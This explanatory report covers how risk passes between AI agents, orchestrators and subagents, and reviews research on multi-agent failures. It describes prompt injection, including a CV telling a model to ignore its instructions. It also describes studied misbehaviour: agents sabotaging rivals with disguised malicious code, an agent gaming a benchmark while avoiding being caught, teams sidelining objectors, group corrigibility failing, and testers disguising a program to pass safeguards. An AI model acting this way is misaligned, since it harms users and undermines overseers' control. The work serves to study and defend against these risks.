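# How AI agents inherit risk from the agents they communicate with and the subagents they direct

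## What agents, harnesses and subagents are, and how risk passes between them

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, planning a step, acting through tools and observing the result until the task ends. A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one fragment (a "token") at a time. On its own it can only produce more text. The harness is the software around the model. It reads the model's output, carries out any tool calls in it (such as opening a web page, running a command or editing a file), adds the results to the model's input and runs the model again. The model's input at each step is called its context, and it includes instructions, history, messages and tool results. The model has no other information about its task, so anyone who can get text into the context, including another agent, has some influence over what the agent does next.

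A multi-agent system is two or more agents whose outputs affect one another. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework written for Australia's industry department, count any channel between agents as a link, including messages, calls from one program to another, and files that both agents can open. Ten running copies of one agent count as ten agents, because each has its own context. They consulted companies in mid-2026 and found that few connect agents on purpose. Coding tools were an exception, since they already create worker agents for parts of a job. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, cites the developer Moonshot's claim that its Kimi K2.6 system coordinates up to 300 such workers over 4,000 steps, though this figure has no independent confirmation.

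An agent can cause harm through its own faults or because of something another agent gave it. Inherited risk is the part of an agent's chance of causing harm that comes from the agents that give it instructions, information or permissions. A developer who tests an agent in isolation will not measure this part.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose a user asks for a report on the semiconductor shortage. In the system that Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes, the request goes to an orchestrator, the agent that divides the task, assigns the parts and combines the results. The orchestrator saves its plan to memory, because the harness truncates a context that exceeds 200,000 tokens and the plan could be lost. It then creates three to five subagents at a time, each with a fresh context, a task description written by the orchestrator, and search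 tools. The subagents search in parallel, evaluate what they find, search again and report their findings. The orchestrator reads the reports, creates more subagents if it finds gaps, and writes the answer. A final agent matches the claims to their sources.

Coding requests work similarly. When a user asks Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to fix a login bug, the main agent sends one subagent to search the code and perhaps another to run the tests. The agent that created a subagent is its parent, and agents that neither created nor direct one another are peers. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, subagents can create their own subagents, down to a depth limit, so an orchestrator may be acting on one subagent's account of what another reported.

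Little information passes between a parent agent and its subagent. The subagent normally gets a description of the task without the user's conversation. Anthropic tells developers that only the subagent's final message reaches the parent, not its searches or tool results. Engineers want this because it keeps the parent's context short, but it also means the parent gets a conclusion without the pages the subagent read to reach it. If one of those pages contained something odd, that information reaches the parent only if the subagent includes it in its final message.

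### Five routes

An orchestrator can pass risk to its subagents through instructions and stored notes. In early versions of Anthropic's research system, the orchestrator sometimes wrote tasks as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent researched the 2021 car-chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. None of them malfunctioned, but each interpreted the vague instruction in its own way. Similarly, an error in a project's notes file reaches every subagent that loads the file. Later agents also seem to have difficulty correcting early mistakes. Reid and colleagues cite an experiment by Barrak on a chain of planner, executor and critic, in which a flawed initial plan was the largest single predictor of failure and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors that reached them.

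A parent agent can also pass its permissions to its subagents. Suppose a parent that is allowed to edit and delete files creates a subagent to count the files in a folder. If the subagent receives all of the parent's permissions, a mistake during the count can delete files. Some harnesses pass on most of the parent's tools by default. The usual remedy is least privilege, the rule that each agent gets only the permissions its task needs. In a chain of agents, this means each agent should pass on fewer permissions than it has.

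Risk can pass from a subagent to the orchestrator through the results the subagent reports. For example, a subagent might report that all the tests pass when it has run only half of them, and the orchestrator could then release the code. In the auto mode of Anthropic's Claude Code, a classifier (a separate automatic check) replaces most of the user's approvals. To guard against this risk, the classifier reviews the subagent's work and final report before the orchestrator receives the report.

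Peers affect each other through messages and through shared memory, meaning stored notes or files that several agents can read or write. Reid and colleagues retell a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies work side by side. In mid-2025, four of them were organising an event. One, running OpenAI's o3, referred to a contact list of 93 people that did not exist, and asked another to look it up. The second agent, a Claude Sonnet model, created an empty file with the list's name. From then on, each agent that came across the file treated it as proof that the list was real. The agents searched for four days despite repeated corrections from humans, and each spent more than eight hours on it. This is one anecdote about models that are now old, but it shows how agents can mistake another agent's error for evidence once it is in a shared file, even when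 no attacker is involved.

The fifth route requires no message. Agents built on the same model share its weaknesses, and a subagent that a user defines in Claude Code runs on its parent's model by default. An orchestrator might ask a second copy of a model to check the first copy's reading of a contract. If an ambiguous clause misled the first copy, it will probably mislead the second, and the orchestrator will see both copies agree on the wrong reading. Different models' errors are not fully independent either. Reid and colleagues report a study by Kim and others of more than 350 models, in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. By comparison, two people guessing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. These shared weaknesses make an agent less able to catch problems that arrive by the other four routes.

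### Why a model can take information for an order

Prompt injection is text placed in material an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. David C gives an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A recruiter uses a model to score a CV against a list of requirements. The candidate has hidden a sentence in the CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model follows it.

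David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection to SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's entry separately, so that the database engine never runs the entry as a command, whatever it contains. Language models have no equivalent separation. The developer's instruction and the candidate's CV reach the model as one sequence of tokens, and the model predicts the next token from all of it. Developers can mark off the untrusted part, or train the model to give instructions priority over anything in the data that resembles one. Both measures make a successful injection less likely, but neither creates a strict boundary between instructions and data, and David C expects that prompt injection may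 never have as complete a fix as SQL injection has.

That argument is based on how the models work and doesn't show how often attacks succeed. A well-trained model may resist most attempts, but that is no guarantee, since an attacker can keep rewording them. In *Safety in building agents*, OpenAI advises developers to have each step pass on fixed fields, such as a date or a choice from a list, instead of free text, because injected text can otherwise travel to later steps. OpenAI also says that this reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

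Fixed fields also help with honest mistakes. Reid and colleagues give the example of a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a trip to Sydney. The chatbot passes on the request in a sentence that is accurate but omits the departure city and class of travel. The booking agent fills in both with its usual choices and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. An empty "departure airport" field would have made the booking agent stop and ask.

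In a multi-agent system, an injected instruction can also change its apparent source. If a subagent copies part of a poisoned web page into its summary, the text appears to the orchestrator to come from its own subagent, and the orchestrator does not see the page. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes a compromised subagent that spreads its instructions to an entire network through the trust between peers. It also describes a document that corrupts an agent's long-term memory after the agent retrieves it in a routine search, with the effect appearing weeks later in an unrelated session. The second pattern is especially hard to investigate, because both the day of the injection and the day of the harm may look normal.

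### The confused deputy

Injected text can do only as much damage as the agent's permissions allow, unless the agent can get another agent to act for it. Security engineers have long used the term "confused deputy" for a program with legitimate permissions that a less privileged party induces to misuse them. Suppose a company lets its research agent read the web and lets only its finance agent pay invoices. The research agent follows an instruction injected into a web page and asks the finance agent to pay a certain supplier. The finance agent has the right to pay invoices, so every check on its own permissions succeeds and the payment goes through.

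Reid and colleagues think language-model agents are especially prone to this because developers generally do not train models to question the authority behind a prompt. They also describe a variant in which an agent that lacks a permission creates a new agent that has it. Least privilege helps only in part, since the finance agent needs permission to pay. The example lacks a check, at the moment of payment, on whether the company's own principal (the person or organisation on whose authority an agent acts) wanted this payment.

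David C argues that engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy but have to design around a language model, because it is "inherently confusable". He endorses a rule from an exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model should have no more privileges than a given party while it processes that party's text. For example, a stranger who sends an email has no right to delete files, so a model shouldn't have that right while reading the email.

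The rule is attractive for one agent with one inbox, but it becomes restrictive when applied to subagents. An orchestrator reading a report would have to drop to the privileges of the least trusted source that any of its subagents had read. If they had done research on the open web, the orchestrator would be allowed to do almost nothing. Builders who want an orchestrator that both reads the web and acts will have to relax the rule somewhere.

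### Reliability and trustworthiness

An agent that receives a report has to establish whether the other agent is reliable, meaning that it is right, and whether it is trustworthy, meaning that it is acting for the same principal and nobody has corrupted it. Reid and colleagues treat reliability as success that holds up over repeated trials. The subagent that researched the wrong chip crisis was trustworthy but unreliable. A subagent that skillfully follows an injected instruction is untrustworthy, and its reliability is harmful because it will carry the instruction out.

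Each property needs its own check. Rerunning the tests catches a false report of success, but it won't catch working code that passes them and also sends customer records to a stranger. Confirming who launched an agent doesn't prevent its errors or establish that it can be trusted. Reid and colleagues list three grounds for trusting another agent: direct knowledge of where it comes from, a third party that vouches for it, and its past behaviour, which an adversary can fake. None of these covers what the agent has read since it started, and even a company's own subagent may follow an attacker's instructions after reading a single malicious page.

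### Twenty subagents

A small calculation shows how the number of agents matters, and why shared weaknesses matter as much. Take an orchestrator with 20 subagents, and assume for the sake of the arithmetic that each has a 2% chance of falling to an attacker. If the chances are independent, the probability that all 20 stay clean is 0.98 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 0.67. The probability of losing at least one is the rest:

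1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 0.33

If n agents each have an independent chance p of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With a 2% chance each, 300 subagents bring this to 99.8%. To keep the overall chance at 2% with 20 subagents, each would need a chance of about 0.1%.

If all 20 run on one model and read the same page, an injected sentence has a 2% chance of compromising all of them and otherwise compromises none. The average number of compromised subagents is 0.4 in both cases. Which case is worse depends on how the orchestrator uses the reports. If it acts on any single report, independent failures are far worse, causing trouble in a third of runs rather than one in fifty. If it takes a majority vote, independent failures almost never form a majority, but identical subagents are still wrong 2% of the time, so adding subagents improves safety only to the extent that they fail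 independently.

The formula leaves out contagion, which matters most here. In the extreme case, one compromised subagent corrupts all the others. About a third of runs then end with all 20 subagents compromised, and the average number compromised per run rises from 0.4 to about 6.6. Each subagent's chance of being compromised by a direct attack is still 2%, but its total chance is 33%, with the other 31 points inherited from other subagents. Real systems presumably fall somewhere between no contagion and total contagion.

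The formula also doesn't distinguish between a subagent that can only read files and one that can make payments. It leaves out any check that stops a bad report before the orchestrator acts on it, and the possibility that extra agents might catch one another's mistakes.

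## Teams of agents compared with single agents

Each agent added to a task can introduce errors, but it might also catch errors that other agents make. The calculation with 20 subagents left out this second effect. To find out which effect is larger, researchers have given the same work to a team and to a single agent. Most of these experiments involve no attacker, so any risk an agent inherits comes from ordinary instructions, reports and shared files.

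### Ten steps and a checker

Suppose a task passes through ten steps, each done by a different subagent, and each subagent gets its step right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent and any one of them spoils the result, the chance of a run without errors is:

0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

Four runs in ten go wrong, although each subagent would look reliable in a test of its own step. Now add a checker that reviews every step and catches and repairs 80% of the errors. One error in five gets past it, so the chance of a lasting error at each step falls from 5% to 1%:

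0.99^10 ≈ 0.90

A single agent with the same error rate per step would also finish only 60% of its runs without an error, so this isn't an argument against teams. Dividing the work matters if it changes that error rate. Starting with a fresh context may lower it, and losing information between agents may raise it.

The 90% figure generously assumes that the checker's repairs always work, that it never damages correct work, and that it is equally likely to miss every kind of mistake. If the checker spoils 2% of the correct steps it reviews, the share of clean runs drops to about 75%. If it spoils more than about 4%, the team would do better without a checker.

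The assumption about misses is the most likely to fail, because checker and worker often run on the same model. If half of the workers' errors come from a misreading that the checker shares, the checker catches none of those and 80% of the others. It then catches 40% of errors overall, and 74% of runs are clean. A second checker on the same model raises this only to about 77%, but two checkers with independent misses would raise it to 98%. If the checker shares all of the workers' misreadings, the figure returns to 60%. A developer may not notice this in testing, because a checker can be good at finding errors that a human planted and still miss the ones its own model tends to make.

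Agents running on the same model can behave alike. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 30 agents on one model started building a game at the same time, and 18 of them gave their copy of the code the same name. In another experiment, agents sharing a system with limited capacity all kept resubmitting their jobs, up to 30 times a second. One run had 2.4 million requests and 117 accepted jobs. Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more, because their contexts and models will differ. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson recommends monitoring a group of agents with a model from a different family, which he says is unusual.

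### Teams and single agents on the same tasks

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) is the largest controlled comparison here. It tested 260 configurations, combining nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with six sets of tasks and five ways of organising the work. The five were a single agent and four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents worked separately and a final step joined their outputs without comparing them. In a centralised team, an orchestrator assigned the parts and reviewed the results over several rounds. A decentralised team debated until it reached a consensus, and a hybrid team had both an orchestrator and messages between peers. All five had the same prompts, tools and total computing budget.

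The results depended heavily on the task. The table gives the single agent's average success rate and the relative change when a team did the task instead.

| Task | Single agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
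| Fixing software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One agent can read the regulatory news and another the company's filings while a third looks at its operations, and the orchestrator then combines their findings. Crafting an object in Minecraft can't be usefully split up this way. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the object in three turns. The team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although every agent could already see the inventory, and only the third agent did anything necessary. The team's messages used up budget that the single agent had put into the task. Averaged over all the tasks and types of team, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents, but the results varied so widely that this average is of little use to a developer.

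Kim and colleagues found that teams tended to stop helping once a single agent could do more than about 45% of the tasks. This was the finding that held up best when they corrected for having only six sets of tasks. The software and command-line results are weaker because they rest on 20 tasks per configuration, with a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way. The study also gave teams and single agents equal computing budgets, so each member of a team could use less computation than a single agent could. This isolates the effect of organisation well, but a company that creates subagents usually does so to use more computation on a problem.

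Kim and colleagues also write that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. They estimated these factors from the text the agents produced while working, to measure the extra work that failures of coordination cause. The factors do not mean that an independent team gives 17 times as many wrong answers. For failed tasks, they put the ratio of team to single agent at only about 1.1 to 1.3. The average success rates give similar ratios. Single agents failed 53.4% of their tasks, independent teams 63.0% and centralised teams 53.7%, so an independent team failed about 1.2 times as often as one agent, and a centralised team about equally often.

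The amplification factor also did not predict performance after the researchers controlled for the other measures of coordination. Independent teams have the highest factor, which is odd because they exchange no messages and the study records no coordination failures for them. The success rates are a better guide than the amplification factor to how much risk a team adds.

The same study has the best evidence that review helps. Teams with an orchestrator or a debate made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than a single agent, and 31.4% fewer in financial analysis, where the outputs are numbers and easier to verify. Independent teams made 4.6% more errors than a single agent. Centralised teams were especially good at keeping track of facts established earlier, leaving one out in 8.3% of cases, compared with a baseline of 15.8% to 25.2%. Hybrid teams have more channels of communication,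 but their rate of coordination failures was higher, at 12.4% compared with 1.8% in centralised teams.

These reductions are much smaller than the 80% in the ten-step example. A checker that removed 22.7% of errors in that example would raise the share of error-free runs from 60% to about 67%. The comparison is rough because the measured figure is the net fall in errors over whole tasks, not the share of errors a checker catches at each step.

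Kim and colleagues mixed stronger and weaker models in centralised teams doing web research. In all three model families, teams with strong subagents and a weak orchestrator did better than teams with weak subagents and a strong orchestrator. The result comes from a single set of tasks, but it makes sense if an orchestrator sees only its subagents' conclusions.

### Newer models and larger teams

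The strongest models in that comparison were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025. Anthropic's experiments on newer Claude models support the idea that teams do well when their members don't depend on each other. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects and review each other's findings. Another agent made the final decisions. Running on Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Separate agents that each searched an assigned part of the code found 21 using 6.5 million.

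About half of the flaws the group found were outside the areas the separate agents were told to search. Within those areas, the two methods found about the same number of flaws per token. Only 12 flaws were found by both methods, so the group mostly benefited from searching more widely, which it did by choosing where to look and letting agents specialise. When one agent missed a flaw, it didn't affect the other agents' work.

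Building a computer game together was much harder, because the parts of a program depend on one another. Anthropic let groups of 10 to 80 agents work on one for 12 hours, and all the resulting games were bad. In the groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 changes to the shared code and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980, but few were merged. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their changes, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents merged most of their changes while working on the same files as one another.

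Telling the agents which teams to form, or naming one of them chief executive, made little difference. This qualifies the results for centralised teams. An orchestrator can catch errors by reviewing the other agents' work, but giving an agent a senior title doesn't make it do so.

Larger teams also run into diminishing returns. When Kim and colleagues varied team size from one to nine agents, performance with Gemini 2.0 Flash peaked at seven. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that, for teams building applications, token use per agent was lowest at around eight agents. Token use doesn't measure errors, and neither number is likely to carry over to other kinds of work.

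### Where the errors come from

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri, Pan and colleagues read traces, the step-by-step records of what agents did, and sorted the failures into 14 types in three categories. Accounts of the data differ, apparently because the study went through several versions. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes 150 tasks on five multi-agent frameworks, while *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) describes more than 1,600 traces from seven. Kim and colleagues report that agreement between the people labelling the failures was 0.88, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

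*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the shares for a version with just over 200 traces. Specification problems, such as an ambiguous prompt or a badly defined role, made up 41.8% of the failures, misalignment between agents 36.9%, and poor verification 21.3%. "Misalignment" has a narrow meaning here. *LumiMAS* (2025) lists examples such as an agent withholding information that others need or ignoring what another agent has told it.

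The largest category doesn't require a failure of communication between agents, because a vague instruction could mislead a single agent too. A team adds to the problem, though, because an orchestrator writes new instructions for every subagent. The shares don't show how often teams fail, or whether one agent would have failed less. They might also look different for agents run by different organisations. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that some types of failure, such as losing the conversation history, only arise when agents share a process.

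*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two forecasting cases that illustrate verification and communication failures. In one, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones settled on a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. In the other, agents criticised each other's forecasts and dropped a correct minority view under pressure to agree.

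Anthropic tested whether groups of agents lose information that only one member has. It divided the facts about a decision, such as whom to hire, among four agents. The facts that all four shared favoured the wrong option, and each fact needed to identify the right one was known to only one agent. The agents discussed the decision and then voted. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups running on Mythos 5 did so in about 85% of 400 episodes, and groups on the other models in only 17% to 36%. Random guessing between the two options would be right 50% of the time, so groups on most models did worse than chance. The agents either didn't mention the facts that only they knew or dropped them once the others seemed to agree.

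Making agents trust each other more would not be a safe fix. In a companion experiment, one agent had to choose a route from the reports of four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The agent could detect the lies by comparing overlapping reports, but nobody had told it to. At higher lying rates, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%. An agent more willing to accept a lone dissenting report will do better in the hiring decision but worse with the lying scout, unless it can tell the two situations apart.

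Cemri and colleagues argued that better models would not remove all of these failures, because even capable members can fail in a badly designed organisation. The newer results only partly support this. Mythos 5 did far better than earlier models in both experiments, but its groups still did much worse than a single agent that had all the facts.

### Organisations that behave worse than their members

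A team of agents can finish its task and still behave in ways that its model, working alone, would usually avoid. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared teams of agents with a single agent on the same model. Ten of their 12 tasks were requests to a consultancy, each based on conduct that had led to action by a US federal agency. In one, the client was a regional bank that wanted more customers and higher margins. This task was based on Countrywide Financial, which had pursued those goals through discriminatory lending and faced a settlement of more than $300 million.

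The other two tasks were software projects. The first was a news recommender, with data in which false stories attracted more views. The second was a policy for deciding which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, where treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging them.

With Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on ethics. In the consultancy, the researchers measured ethics by how closely a proposal followed Anthropic's published principles for Claude, and single agents scored 2.92 points higher on a seven-point scale. Part of the gap came from refusals, which received perfect ethics scores and were more common among single agents, but without them the gap was still 2.27 points. A model assigned these scores, so the researchers also asked crowdworkers to rate 74 proposals without telling them which kind of system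 had written each one. The crowdworkers also rated the single agents' proposals higher, with an average of 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.38 for the organisations' proposals. They were not ethicists, and their scores correlated only moderately with the model's.

The transcripts suggest how it arose. A manager agent divided the task, and any constraint it left out of a subtask tended to be lost. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, did them without considering who might be harmed. Agents with broader roles did raise concerns by email, but the others ignored them and later stopped writing to them. The organisation could therefore continue the work after one agent refused, whereas a single agent's refusal ends it.

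Review inside the teams didn't help much either. In one run of the recommender project, an agent wrote an evaluation script around a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague had built a more balanced algorithm, but approved the script without mentioning the conflict. Reviewers generally ran the existing tests and then approved the work. In the ten-step example, a reviewer like this would have a catch rate close to zero for the errors that mattered here. Shen and colleagues also added simple forms of review, but these did not close the gap.

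Part of the gap in ethics scores between teams and single agents may reflect the teams' greater ability rather than weaker restraint. The software projects set profit against ethics by construction, so a more effective system would nearly always score worse on ethics. The teams also tried a wider range of methods than the single agents, which made them more likely to find solutions that were both cheap and harmful. But greater ability doesn't explain why agents dropped the colleagues who objected.

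The gap between single agents and teams also depends on the model. With the newer Opus 4.5, it shrank from 0.483 (on a scale from 0 to 1) to 0.045 in the consultancy and from 0.154 to 0.007 in the sepsis project. In the recommender project, Opus 4.5 behaved better both alone and in a team, but the gap stayed at 0.142. Sonnet 4 had a large gap. The two OpenAI models showed no general gap, but this isn't very reassuring because GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when it worked alone, and GPT-5-mini often failed to send emails in the right format. The organisation's structure made little difference across 90 variants with 3 to 16 agents.

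All of this supports the limited claim that testing a model alone doesn't establish how a team built from it will behave. Anderson argues more generally that a group may lack a safety property that all its members have. Good conduct is one such property, and willingness to accept human control may be another.

### When waiting for a human stops paying

*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) uses game theory to study corrigibility. An agent is corrigible if it lets humans oversee it, correct it and shut it down. The paper starts from the off-switch game (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017), in which an agent can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for a human who will either approve the action or switch the agent off.

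Suppose the agent thinks there is a 60% chance that the action is worth 10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10), and switching off is worth 0. If the human always judges correctly, waiting is worth 6 on average, because the human approves the good action and blocks the bad one. The agent waits out of self-interest, since the human knows whether the action is good and the agent doesn't.

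This reasoning weakens as the agent becomes more certain or the human less reliable. If the agent's belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and β stands for how error-prone the human is, Agrawal and colleagues prove that the agent will wait only if:

|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β

An earlier version of the paper gives a two-agent example in which two countries each have an AI system that watches for cyberattacks, and both systems detect a threat to undersea cables. The first number in each cell is the payoff to system A and the second is the payoff to system B.

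| | B acts | B waits | B is off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A acts | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 4, 0 |
| A waits | 2, 4 | 6, 6 | 5, 0 |
| A is off | 0, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |

A test of A on its own assumes that B is off. Waiting gives A 5, acting gives it 4 and switching off gives it 0, so A waits and counts as corrigible. The table is symmetrical, so the same is true of B. When both are running, A still prefers to wait if it expects B to wait, because waiting gives it 6 and acting gives it 4. But if A expects B to act, waiting gives it 2 and acting gives it 3, so A acts. B reasons in the same way.

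The game therefore has two stable outcomes, in which neither system can gain by changing only its own choice. Either both wait and get 6 each, or both act and get 3 each. Agrawal and colleagues call a group corrigible only if waiting is each agent's best choice in every stable outcome, so this pair fails the test even though each system passes it on its own.

The bad outcome requires a good deal of suspicion. If A believes that B will act with probability p, acting is worth 4 − p to A and waiting is worth 6 − 4p, so acting is better only when p is above two thirds. The two systems could also avoid the problem by agreeing to wait, because neither would gain from breaking the agreement. If the reward for moving first were larger, the threshold would fall and such an agreement might not hold.

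The published version of the paper also identifies a case in which a group of corrigible agents is itself corrigible. This happens when the value of both agents acting equals the sum of the values of each acting alone, as it might for two agents repairing unrelated machines. Agrawal and colleagues call this result "knife-edge" because group corrigibility can fail in several cases where the actions interact. The argument assumes that agents calculate expected payoffs and know each other's beliefs. Language models only loosely resemble such agents, so the proof shows that the failure is possible but not how common it is.

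### Three agents, one codebase

Anthropic observed something similar when it gave three copies of the same Claude model the job of rewriting one program, which ran on a machine they could all reach. It told each copy to use a different programming language, and none of them knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 episodes for each model and let the copies work for up to four hours in each episode.

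The agents didn't need to exchange messages to come into conflict. Each found that something kept undoing its work, and all the models quickly took this for deliberate obstruction. They then protected their own changes and sabotaged their rivals by disabling each other's accounts, running scripts that repeatedly searched for and killed competing processes, and installing malicious code disguised as another agent's. Any one of these instructions would have been harmless with a single agent, which would have had no rivals. The conflict came from combining the instructions without telling the agents.

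The agents had enough control over the shared machine to lock each other out. With least privilege, none of them could have disabled another's account. Only the model's behaviour limited the damage. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent shutting out the others or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. The agents worked out that the others were following conflicting instructions and were not hostile. In many of these runs, they removed their malicious code, left apologies in the shared files and asked for a human to step in.

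The outcomes were less orderly than the 98% figure suggests. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent first locked the others out and only later reversed this. A truce could also bypass the users. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents agreed to a contest to see which language ran fastest. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but still favour it, and reminded itself not to be caught "metric shopping". When it won, the other two agents gave up the work their users had asked for.

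## What a subagent receives from its parent: the OpenClaw tests

A subagent can start work with far more than its task requires, including its parent's conversation, files and permissions. In *When Child Inherits*, Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026) studied what happens when some of that material is malicious. They assumed that an attacker had already got text into one agent, for example through a group chat or an email, and asked how the harm could spread from there.

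### How OpenClaw creates subagents

Their main subject was OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that users can talk to through chat services such as Discord. Within a few months of its release, it was one of the most popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub.

An OpenClaw agent creates a subagent by calling a tool with a description of the task. According to OpenClaw's *Sub-agents*, the subagent runs in its own session, a separate conversation with its own history, and by default reports its result to the parent agent. The parent can do other work while the subagent runs.

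Cai and colleagues distinguish two kinds of subagent. A task-oriented subagent starts from a prepared prompt, does one job and returns the result. A session-based subagent keeps its conversation open for further messages, for instance from a user in a chat window. In the version of OpenClaw they tested, a new session-based subagent received the parent's chat history and tool settings. It could also fall back on the parent's stored logins.

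### A tree of agents and three rules

Cai and colleagues describe a multi-agent system as a tree in which the main agent is the root and every other agent has exactly one parent. Each subagent has a role, a set of powers (such as creating or stopping other agents) and a memory mode, which determines whether it inherits all of its parent's memory, a part that the parent selects, or none.

Suppose a main agent creates a researcher and a bookkeeper, and the researcher creates a translator. Three invariants, or conditions that should always hold, limit what these agents can do.

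The memory invariant says that a subagent may inherit only what its mode allows. If m(a) is the parent's memory, m(b) is the subagent's and σ(a, b) is the part the parent selected, then:

- full: m(b) ⊆ m(a)
- partial: m(b) ⊆ σ(a, b)
- none: m(b) = ∅

The symbol ⊆ means that the set on its left contains nothing outside the set on its right. If the researcher selects one document for the translator, the translator shouldn't also receive the researcher's chat with the user.

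The resource invariant limits a subagent b to the tools its role needs: Access(b) ⊆ τ(role of b), where τ lists the tools for each role. A translator's list might include a dictionary but no tool for running commands.

Under the termination invariant, an agent may stop another only if it has the power to stop agents and is either the other agent's parent or the main agent. The researcher may stop the translator but not the bookkeeper.

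These rules are only as good as the policy someone writes down. A parent in full mode can pass a malicious instruction to its subagent without breaking the memory invariant, because that rule limits how much the subagent receives, regardless of whether it is safe. The resource invariant needs a list of tools for every role, and OpenClaw had no such list. When Cai and colleagues report a violation, they often mean that OpenClaw lacked a rule they think it should have, not that it broke one of its own.

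### Inherited memory

To test whether a subagent inherits its parent's memory, the researchers told the main agent to read a certain file and report its contents whenever a user's message contained the word "popcorn". They then had it create a subagent to tell jokes about history, and said nothing to the subagent about the instruction or the file. When they later sent the subagent a message containing "popcorn", it read the file and reported its contents.

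The memory invariant fails here if the subagent should have received only what it needed to tell jokes. An attacker's instruction could spread the same way. If every new agent receives a full copy of its parent's memory, one injection into the main agent's context reaches every agent below it. Cai and colleagues note that task-oriented subagents are partly protected, because an injection reaches them only if it is in the part of the context that goes into their prompt.

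A parent that ignores an injected instruction can still pass it to a subagent that follows it, because the harness copies the conversation either way. Each copy gives the attacker another chance. If each agent independently has a 2% chance of following the instruction, creating 20 subagents with full copies of the conversation raises the chance that at least one agent follows it from 2% to about 35%.

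A clean context would remove this risk, but it would help much less once the parent has followed the injection, because the parent writes the subagent's task and can include the attacker's instruction in it.

The popcorn test shows that a rule can pass to a subagent with an unrelated job, but the rule was harmless and came from the agent's legitimate user. A model might have refused a harmful one. The researchers changed the file after creating the subagent. The subagent reported the new contents accurately, and they took this as a sign that inheritance was "live". A simpler explanation is that the subagent had inherited the rule and opened the file when it saw the word.

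The claim that an injection reaches every descendant also needs a qualification. By default, the tested version of OpenClaw did not let subagents use the tool for creating agents, so the tree would have only one level below the main agent unless a user changed the settings.

### Tools beyond the task

A subagent in that version received every available tool by default, except four for managing sessions. It could run commands, change files, browse the web and use any installed plugin, whatever its job was. This breaks the resource invariant and least privilege.

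The researchers tested this with a subagent whose starting prompt had nothing to do with running commands. They told it to run a program disguised as an audio file and to set the program to start whenever the user logged in. The subagent did both, and the program ran again after the computer restarted. OpenClaw never blocked a step or asked the user to confirm one. On a real machine, an attacker could keep running code after the agent's session ended.

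Two details limit what this test shows. The setup mostly used OpenClaw's default settings, but the researchers had turned on command-line access themselves. They also disguised the program to get past the model vendor's safeguards, which suggests that the model might have refused an undisguised one. The model therefore offered some protection, but OpenClaw provided no further safeguard when it failed.

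Excess tools make inherited memory more dangerous. A joke-telling subagent that inherits a malicious instruction can do little harm if it can only write text, but in this version it could also run commands.

### Memory that goes out of date

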